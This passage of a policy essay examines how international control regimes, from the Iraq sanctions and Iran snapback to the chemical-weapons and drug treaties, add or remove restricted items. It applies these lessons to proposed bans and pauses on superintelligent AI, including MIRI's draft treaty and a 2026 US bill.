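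Any permanent member of the UN Security Council can veto a new measure. It can also keep an open-ended measure in force, because ending one takes a new decision, which it can block. The legal scholar David Caron called this the "reverse veto" in *The Legitimacy of the Collective Authority of the Security Council* (1993). Vitalik Buterin's scheme for pausing AI computing would also create a reverse veto.

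Caron was writing about Iraq. In August 1990, four days after Iraq invaded Kuwait, the Council banned almost all trade with it and set no end date. After the war, in April 1991, the Council resolved that the ban on Iraqi exports would end once it agreed that Iraq had completed its disarmament of weapons of mass destruction. The United States or Britain could block that agreement and keep the sanctions in place indefinitely, even if the other 13 members were satisfied.

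President George H. W. Bush said in 1991 that UN sanctions on Iraq would stay in place as long as Saddam Hussein remained in power. In 1997 Secretary of State Madeleine Albright rejected the view that the sanctions should end once Iraq complied with its obligations on weapons. A single member of the Security Council had in effect changed the condition for ending the sanctions without a vote.

The reverse veto was only one reason the sanctions on Iraq lasted. Iraq obstructed inspectors and concealed a biological weapons program until 1995, so there were good reasons to distrust it, and several other governments did. Yet American investigators concluded after the 2003 invasion that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared stocks of chemical weapons in 1991. The threat that justified the sanctions had mostly gone within months, but the Council was unable to confirm this for a decade. Officials running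 a regime against black balls would also find it hard to prove that something no longer exists.

As support for the sanctions weakened, the Council softened them. From late 1996 Iraq could sell oil under UN supervision to pay for food and medicine. The general trade ban lasted nearly 13 years and ended in May 2003, after an American-led invasion had removed the government it targeted. An arms embargo remained, and the Council kept the 1991 disarmament restrictions in place until December 2010.

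Caron's remedy was to write a different voting rule for termination into the original resolution. Members are more willing to accept such a rule before they know which of them will want to use it.

### Iran and the power of the default

The negotiators of the 2015 Iran nuclear deal planned in detail how UN restrictions on Iran would end. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear program, and the Security Council lifted its sanctions and set October 18, 2025, as the date the remaining restrictions would expire. Expiry required no vote, so no permanent member could keep the restrictions in place by vetoing a resolution to end them.

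This created the opposite danger, that Russia or China might veto new sanctions if Iran broke the deal. The negotiators therefore added the "snapback" procedure. Any remaining party to the deal could complain that Iran was seriously violating it. The Council then had 30 days to pass a resolution *continuing* the relief from sanctions, and if it did not, the old sanctions returned. Russia and China could not use a veto to preserve the relief, because a veto can only block a resolution, and continuing the relief required passing one.

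| Arrangement | What happens if the Council cannot agree | What one permanent member can do alone |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq sanctions, 1990 | They continue | Prevent their end |
| Iran restrictions under the 2015 deal | They expire in October 2025 | Prevent an extension |
| Snapback, after a complaint | The old sanctions return in 30 days | Prevent the relief from continuing |

The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran began exceeding its limits the following year. When the United States tried to use the snapback in 2020, most of the Council said a country that had left the deal could not invoke it. Britain, France and Germany, which were still parties, filed a complaint on August 28, 2025, seven weeks before the restrictions were due to expire. On September 19 a resolution to continue the relief failed, with four votes out of 15. A Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay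 also got four, and the sanctions returned on September 27. Iran, Russia and China called the procedure invalid and said they regarded the restrictions as having expired in October.

So the default did not decide the outcome by itself. The expiry date had stood for ten years, but a procedure in the same agreement overrode it three weeks before it arrived. This worked as a way to punish violations, since the deal would have been worth little if Iran could ignore it and still collect the reward. But it made the date a much weaker guarantee that restrictions would end. The old sanctions resolutions had no expiry date, so their return also restored the reverse veto.

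The drafters of a global monitoring agreement would have to make a similar choice. If members had a veto, one reckless government could end monitoring by blocking its renewal or, if monitoring continued by default, block a decision to stop it. The drafters could avoid both problems by letting, say, two-thirds of the members renew the monitoring, with no vetoes. But the most powerful states would probably insist on a veto, as they did when they founded the United Nations, and a regime without those states would not be global. The final dispute over Iran also shows that members may disagree about whether a power has legally ended, and that the regime continues in the countries that want it while they disagree.

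### What a world regime might lack

In nearly every case where a power was scaled back, someone outside the system helped. Snowden met the journalists in Hong Kong and then stayed in Russia, out of reach of American prosecutors. Newspapers in more than one country published the files he had taken. An employee who copied a worldwide regime's files while wearing a surveillance tag might be caught before getting away, and would have no country outside the regime to flee to.

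Courts ended indefinite detention in Britain and undermined the phone-records program, and governments obeyed them partly because voters and opponents would have punished them for refusing. In Washington, the opposition let Section 702 lapse because it feared how its rivals would use the law. Singapore had the weakest domestic opposition of these countries, but it could see from its neighbors' reopening that life without check-ins was safe. If all countries must end their monitoring together or not at all, none can first see how another fares without it.

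A world regime that states had negotiated could leave national courts, parliaments and newspapers in place, and member governments would have reason to watch one another. That rivalry may not be enough, however. In the case of Iraq, the Council had plenty of rival states, but its voting rule let one of them prevent the others from acting. If a superpower imposed the regime, there would be fewer outsiders to check it, and if a tyrant captured it, there might soon be none.

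Giving up a power by mistake would also be more dangerous under a global regime. The NSA lost a tool that had produced almost nothing, and Canada went six years without two police powers before restoring them. Neither government believed that letting a power go, even for a few months, might allow somebody to kill a billion people. If a homemade bomb could destroy a city, officials would demand far stronger proof before they stopped any monitoring, and an accident during a trial shutdown could end discussion of scaling back for a generation. The domestic cases therefore probably make scaling back look easier than it would be.

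Singapore kept the registrations so that it could restart tracking quickly. The same approach would make a global regime easier to suspend, because suspending it would feel less final. But it would also leave the system in place for whoever governed next, which is what Sanchez feared about the cameras.

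## Whether a list of banned capabilities can be shortened as well as lengthened

Removing one entry from the banned list should be easier than ending the whole regime, because monitoring would continue and officials could see what happened after the ban was lifted. If officials couldn't remove entries, every mistaken ban would stay in place.

The list would have to grow, since people will keep discovering dangerous methods. But there would be good reasons to shorten it too. Someone might invent a vaccine that made a listed virus manageable. A forbidden material might turn out to have valuable uses. And officials would have listed some harmless things, because they had to decide before anyone knew which were dangerous.

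### When a ban is worth its cost

A short formula shows how these reasons fit together. Let *p* be the probability that a capability is a black ball, *L* the loss if it is, and *B* the benefit that people give up if it is not. If officials allow the capability, the expected loss is *pL*. If they ban it, the expected cost is (1 − *p*)*B*. The ban is worthwhile when *pL* is larger than (1 − *p*)*B*, which is the same as

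*p* > *B* / (*L* + *B*)

If *L* is 1,000 times *B*, the threshold is 1/1,001, or about 0.1 percent. For example, *L* might be the 1.2 billion people a black ball would kill, and *B* the 1.2 million people a medicine would save. Officials should then ban the research behind the medicine if they think it has more than about a one in a thousand chance of producing a black ball.

Most entries on such a list would be harmless even if the officials reasoned perfectly. If a list has 200 capabilities, each with a 0.5 percent chance of being a black ball, then on average one is a black ball and 199 are not. Each ban is still worthwhile, because it avoids an expected loss of 5*B* while giving up slightly less than *B*. But people would gain a great deal if they could find out which bans they didn't need.

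The same formula shows when to lift one of these bans.

| What changes | Threshold for a ban | Chance of a black ball | Best decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.1% | 0.5% | Keep the ban |
| A vaccine cuts the possible loss by 99% | 9.1% | 0.5% | Lift it |
| New uses make the benefit ten times larger | 1% | 0.5% | Lift it |
| Research makes a black ball ten times less likely | 0.1% | 0.05% | Lift it |

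The formula assumes that a ban works perfectly and that enforcing it has no drawbacks. If a ban prevented only half of the disasters, the threshold would double to about 0.2 percent. If enforcing it required new surveillance with a 1 percent chance of producing a tyranny as bad as the black ball, the threshold would rise to about 1.1 percent. Once the surveillance existed, though, adding another entry would have few further drawbacks. Officials who considered entries one at a time could therefore approve hundreds of them without anyone weighing the drawbacks of the whole list.

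The result also depends heavily on *L*, which nobody can measure. If *L* counts every future generation that extinction would prevent, it could be so large that the slightest suspicion would justify a ban and no realistic amount of evidence would justify lifting it. But future generations would also benefit from a harmless technology, so *B* should include those benefits too.

### Bans that block the evidence for lifting them

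The threshold is the same for adding a ban and for keeping one, but a ban is harder to remove because it can stop the research that would show it was unnecessary.

If *L* is 1,000 times *B*, a ban is worthwhile when the odds of a black ball are higher than 1 to 1,000. Suppose a capability has a 2 percent chance of being a black ball, or odds of 1 to 49, and scientists have a test that every harmless capability passes but only a tenth of black balls pass. One pass lowers the odds to 1 to 490. A pass on a second, independent test lowers them to 1 to 4,900, which is below the threshold, so officials should lift the ban. But if the ban covers the tests as well, the probability stays at 2 percent and the ban remains, even though there is a 98 percent chance that the capability is harmless.

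Adding an entry takes much less evidence than removing one. The odds that a capability is a black ball might start at 1 to 10,000. One alarming result, of a kind 20 times more common with black balls than with harmless capabilities, would raise the odds to 1 to 500, enough to justify a ban.

American research on cannabis had a milder version of this problem. From 1968 until 2021, the University of Mississippi was the only federally licensed grower of cannabis for research. In 2016 the Drug Enforcement Administration refused to loosen its controls on the drug, partly because there were no adequate, well-controlled studies proving it worked as a medicine. The controls had themselves made such studies slower and harder to run, though not impossible.

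One remedy is to let a few licensed sites study what is illegal everywhere else. Governments did this with smallpox, keeping the virus in one American and one Russian laboratory after vaccination had eradicated the disease. The danger is a leak. In the example with a 2 percent chance of a black ball, the average benefit from clearing a harmless capability would be about 0.98*B*, while the average harm from a leak would be 20*B*, so the research is worthwhile if the chance of a leak is below about 5 percent. A secure building might keep the chance that low for a virus, but doing so would be much harder for a recipe that a researcher could remember and pass on.

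Periodic review is another common remedy, but reviewers without new evidence will probably reach the same decision as before. Reviews would be more useful if officials had to name in advance the findings that would persuade them to lift a ban, and then had to pay for the research. When the reasons for a ban are secret, outsiders can't supply the missing evidence.

A third possibility is to shift the burden of proof over time. Officials could ban something on suspicion at first, but after ten years they would have to produce evidence of danger or let the ban lapse. The weakness is that a black ball does not become safer with age, so officials who have learned nothing in ten years have no better reason to lift the ban than they had on the first day. The rule does give them a reason to do the research, which matters if they are the only people allowed to do it. It would be less reckless if the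 burden shifted in stages, with licensed research after a few years, an independent review later, and limited use before full legalization.

### The moving line of 1946

The Americans who first planned the international control of nuclear energy expected their list of dangerous activities to need revision. In *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, written for the State Department less than a year after the bombing of Hiroshima, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) proposed that an international Atomic Development Authority carry out all the dangerous activities itself and leave the safe ones to countries and companies.

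An activity counted as dangerous if it helped to solve any of three problems: getting the raw materials, producing enough plutonium or uranium-235, and making a weapon from them. Uranium mining therefore counted as dangerous, even though a mine alone cannot produce a bomb. Enrichment, plutonium production and research on atomic explosives were also on the list. The safe activities included using radioactive tracers in medicine and running small research reactors.

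*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* argues against giving the Authority control of everything. Restrictions on harmless work would irritate people and could lose the scheme their support, and scientists outside the Authority would help keep it from becoming inbred and overcentralized. The report admits that the line between safe and dangerous "will not stay fixed," and holds that no agency would deserve confidence unless it was qualified to keep re-examining that line.

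The design largely avoided the problem of missing evidence. Countries would be forbidden to research explosives, but the Authority would do its own research, so it could recognize misuse and notice when new knowledge had made an activity safer or more dangerous. Outside experts would also take part in the dangerous work, so the Authority's staff would not be the only people able to judge it.

The weakest part of the line was "denaturing," which meant mixing bomb material with a substance that made it much harder to use in a weapon. The consultants classed power reactors that ran on denatured fuel as safe, with some supervision, because turning the fuel from one reactor into a few weapons might take two or three years. But they warned that new techniques could change this. The public soon overestimated how much protection denaturing gave, and a panel of scientists added a clarification that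 now accompanies *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*.

The caution proved right, because denaturing works fairly well for uranium but badly for plutonium. Most of today's power reactors use uranium that is too dilute for a bomb. But in 1962 the United States successfully tested a weapon made from plutonium that it later described as reactor-grade. If the Authority had existed, it would have needed to move some reactors from the safe list to the dangerous one. This supports the case for a movable line, though here the line would have moved toward more control.

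The American financier Bernard Baruch presented a revised plan to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission in June 1946. He kept the idea of a line that the Authority would re-examine, and he added punishment for violators that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto, so that a great power could not shield itself after breaking the rules. Removing the veto from decisions about the list as well would have prevented a reverse veto.

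The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan because it refused to give up its veto. It had reason to distrust majority votes, since the United States could usually count on a majority in the United Nations at the time. The 12-member Commission approved the plan in December 1946 by 10 votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Security Council, where the Soviet veto applied, never adopted it. The Authority was well designed, but because it was never created, we don't know how it would have acted once its staff and budget depended on the dangerous list.

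### Nerve agents and cannabis

Two later treaties do have records of changes to their lists. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993, has lists of chemicals that governments must declare and let inspectors check. Any member country can propose a change. The head of the organization that runs the treaty evaluates it, and an Executive Council of 41 countries recommends accepting or rejecting it. The recommendation takes effect if no member objects within 90 days. If one does, all the members decide at their next conference, by consensus if possible and otherwise by a two-thirds vote. One country can therefore delay a change but can't block it alone.

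In March 2018 attackers in the English city of Salisbury poisoned a former Russian spy with a Novichok, one of a group of nerve agents that the lists did not include. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of these chemicals that October. The Council backed them in January 2019, but an objection sent the proposal to the full conference. Russia, which Britain blamed for the attack, proposed additions of its own. The conference adopted both proposals by consensus in November 2019, and the additions, the first changes ever made to the lists, took effect the following June.

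Thirteen months would be far too slow if a blogger had just posted instructions for mass destruction. The delay mattered less for Novichoks, which were already illegal as weapons because the treaty forbids using any toxic chemical as a weapon, listed or not. Listing them mainly brought in declarations and inspections. A chemical taken off the list would also still be illegal as a weapon, which makes removal less frightening. Research can continue too, because each country may keep up to a tonne in total of the most dangerous listed chemicals for medical, research and protective purposes.

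A regime against black balls could only partly copy this. A ban on harmful purposes works when inspectors can find the factory, or when the threat of punishment deters people. It would not stop someone who is willing to die and needs only glass and a battery to make a weapon.

The 1961 Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs similarly divides the work between experts and governments. A member country or the World Health Organization (WHO) can propose a change, WHO experts make a recommendation, and the 53 countries on the UN's Commission on Narcotic Drugs decide by a simple majority of those voting.

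Cannabis had been in two of the treaty's schedules since 1961. Schedule I imposes the standard controls, and Schedule IV adds stricter ones for drugs considered especially harmful and of little medical value. WHO's expert committee first formally reviewed cannabis in 2018, and in January 2019 WHO recommended removing it from Schedule IV. The Commission postponed its decision twice. On December 2, 2020, it accepted the recommendation by 27 votes to 25, with one abstention, so one country switching from yes to no would have produced a tie and defeated it.

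| | Novichok agents, 2019 | Cannabis, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Who proposed the change | Three member countries, and separately Russia | WHO |
| Who decided | All member countries, after a Council recommendation | 53 countries, after an expert recommendation |
| Majority needed | Two-thirds, if there was no consensus | More than half of those voting |
| Time from proposal to decision | About 13 months | About 22 months |
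| Result | Chemicals added | One of two sets of controls removed |

The cannabis vote shows that countries can loosen an international control even when many of them object. But the change was small. Cannabis stayed in Schedule I, so countries still had to forbid its recreational use, and the Commission adopted none of WHO's five other recommendations on cannabis. The vote also came 15 years after Canada approved, in 2005, a cannabis-based spray for pain from multiple sclerosis.

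The cannabis proposal would have fallen nine votes short under the voting rule of a companion treaty from 1971. That treaty, which covers drugs such as LSD, requires two-thirds of all 53 members, or 36 votes, to change a schedule.

The Commission can also impose temporary controls on a new drug while WHO is still studying it, but it has no matching power to relax controls temporarily. In the years around the cannabis vote, it added dozens of synthetic drugs to the schedules. Chemists kept inventing new drugs to get around the existing bans, so these additions alone are not evidence of a bias toward adding. The long time it took to correct a doubtful entry is better evidence of one.

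### A draft treaty on superintelligence

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit that published Barnett and Scher's research agenda, has drafted a treaty that would create a list of this kind for AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would delay AI that is smarter than humans at every cognitive task, potentially for decades, until people had put proper safeguards in place. It would limit the computing power developers could use to train an AI system and restrict dangerous research.

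MIRI's *Summary* (2026) calls catastrophe the most likely outcome if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods, so MIRI does not rely on a one in a thousand chance. The draft also considers people who put the chance of extinction at "only" 10 percent. At that probability, the formula favors a ban unless the benefits of superintelligence are worth more than a ninth of the loss, which they might be if it cured most diseases. If someone values the benefits at half the loss, the formula favors a ban only when *p* is above one-third. Much of the dispute over superintelligence is therefore about how large the benefits would be and whether people could have most of them without it.

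A limit on computing power needs regular revision even if nobody's opinion of the danger changes. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given result to a third each year, developers would need about a ninth as much after two years, and a limit that once stopped them would no longer do so. Officials would have to keep lowering the limit to give the same protection, and each reduction would affect additional harmless projects, such as medical models of a similar size.

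The draft's condition for ending the halt has an advantage over a fixed date, because the halt would not expire while the danger continued. But someone has to judge whether the safeguards are good enough, and as with the Iraq sanctions, the rule for certifying them would matter as much as the condition itself. If certification had to be unanimous, a single government that was behind in AI could prolong the halt for its own benefit.

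People would also need research to develop the safeguards. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on the treaty, Scher (2025) acknowledged that inspectors would find it hard to distinguish benign AI work from dangerous work. An experiment that shows why a model deceives its users might also show developers how to make a more capable one. Inspectors who forbade every doubtful experiment could block the work that would let the halt end, but if they allowed every experiment with a safety label, companies could continue their ordinary research under that label. Barnard and colleagues would probably have given the doubtful experiments to an international laboratory. That might be easier for AI than for nuclear weapons in one respect, since inspectors could count the computers, but thieves could move a model across a border much faster than a reactor.

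### The American bill and its precursor traits

The US bill shows how much depends on the wording of a definition. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reported that it would permanently ban superintelligence and temporarily pause work on the most advanced AI, with penalties of up to 20 years in prison. The bill was unlikely to pass Congress.

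The permanent ban covers more than superintelligence itself. The bill forbids anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any "superintelligence precursor characteristic," defined as a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). The bill lists six such traits, including the capacity to automate AI research or greatly speed it up, and one that concerns hacking. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also mentions the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions.

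Reason, a libertarian magazine, objects that this would outlaw systems that companies already use. Its best evidence is the sponsors' statement in their own press release that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI." The objection is persuasive as a reading of the text, despite Casar's statement that the bill would not pause all AI. A system needs only one trait to fall under the ban, and many ordinary chatbots can deceive people. The sponsors could reply that existing systems are already dangerous and that the ban should cover them. They would then need to count the loss of those systems as part of *B*, along with the loss of the medical and scientific progress that ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank, expects from more capable ones.

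Congress could change the six traits by passing another law. That would take a majority in each chamber, usually the support of 60 of the 100 senators to end debate, and the president's signature. The phrase "could lead to" makes the definition easier to widen than to narrow. Without waiting for Congress, prosecutors could argue that the definition covers a seventh trait, but they could not remove one of the six.

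The sponsors revised the definition of superintelligence before introducing the bill, when this was still easy. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an early summary by Sanders and Casar, included systems that "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes the version introduced about three weeks later, which covers systems that beat human performance in most domains or tasks. If the bill became law, the same correction would need as many votes as any other law.

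The ban on possession could also keep scientists from learning whether a trait is as dangerous as the bill assumes. An outside researcher would have to possess a deceptive model to study it, and the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as deliberate ones. Under the early summary, the new Department of Artificial Intelligence would monitor advanced systems and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, so officials would presumably see some of the evidence. But if only the department had that evidence, nobody outside it could check a decision to keep a ban.

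The bill's temporary pause has a different weakness. It applies to systems trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations, and Stan reports that it would end when the department was fully staffed and had set clear rules. A Congress that disliked AI could prolong the pause without voting to extend it, by refusing to fund the department, and the Senate could do the same by refusing to confirm its leader. An earlier Sanders bill, on data centers, explicitly kept construction frozen until Congress passed a law that expressly ended the freeze, according to Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*.

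The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, written before the full text of the act was available, accepts that the world may need a pause of several years, until people have better ideas about regulation and about making AI behave as intended. But he opposes a permanent ban by one country. His position fits the formula well if research is likely to lower *p*, but less well if superintelligence would remain dangerous however much people learned, because a pause that ended on schedule would then only postpone the disaster.

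### Choosing how to revise the list

The way a list is revised affects which mistakes are more likely and who could take control of the list.

| Design | Mistake it favors | How someone could capture it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed text, such as traits written into a law | Old bans remain and new dangers go unlisted | Shape the original wording, then block amendments |
| Expert body, such as the Authority proposed in 1946 | Needless bans, if experts fear blame for a disaster | Control appointments, budgets or the experts' future jobs |
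| Supermajority vote, such as the 1971 drug treaty's | Whatever is already on the list stays | Assemble just over a third of the votes |
| Automatic review, with bans lapsing unless renewed | Needed bans end by accident or through deadlock | Delay the review or withhold the evidence |

With a fixed list, people at least know what is illegal, and officials can't quietly add their opponents' work to it. These advantages matter in a country where people distrust the government. But a fixed list would be nearly useless against a newly discovered method.

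An expert body can act quickly and understand the evidence, but its members have more reason to keep a ban than to lift it. If they lift a ban and a city is destroyed, everyone will know who made the decision, but if they keep a needless ban, nobody can identify the patients who died because of it. Companies could press the experts to lift a ban, or to keep one that hurts their competitors. NIST will face the same pressures on a smaller scale with the DNA hazard list it is to maintain.

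A supermajority rule protects against both hasty bans and hasty removals, but not equally once officials can add entries in an emergency. Under the 1971 rule, 18 of the 53 countries can block any change. If an emergency order had already put something on the list, the same 18 could keep it there. A regime could instead let an emergency ban lapse unless a supermajority votes to keep it, but then 18 countries could legalize a black ball.

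Automatic review would remove the most needless bans, but it could also do the most damage. Suppose a review of the earlier list, which has 200 entries and one black ball on average, releases 70 percent of the harmless entries but has a 10 percent chance of releasing a given black ball. People gain about 139*B* from the harmless technologies, against an expected loss of 100*B*. The review is narrowly worthwhile, but it would not be if the chance of releasing a black ball rose above about 14 percent. If the list contained two black balls on average, that limit would fall to about 7 percent.

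Combining expert and government control could avoid some of these errors. Experts could add a capability to the list within hours, but the entry would expire after 90 days unless a majority of governments confirmed it. After confirmation, a majority of governments could still remove it. Licensed scientists outside the expert body could study the capability from the day it was listed. The rules could also require new evidence before the experts relisted a capability, so that they couldn't renew a rejected ban every 90 days.

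Even under this design, governments would be voting on dangers they might not understand. The rule for removing a capability from the list could therefore depend on whether the removal could be reversed. If officials lifted the ban on glass and trouble followed, they could ban it again, although much of the glass would already be in people's homes. They could not take back a published recipe for a pathogen, because people would already know it. A simple majority might be enough to allow a material back under supervision, while publishing a recipe could require a much larger majority and a defense against the pathogen that was already in use.
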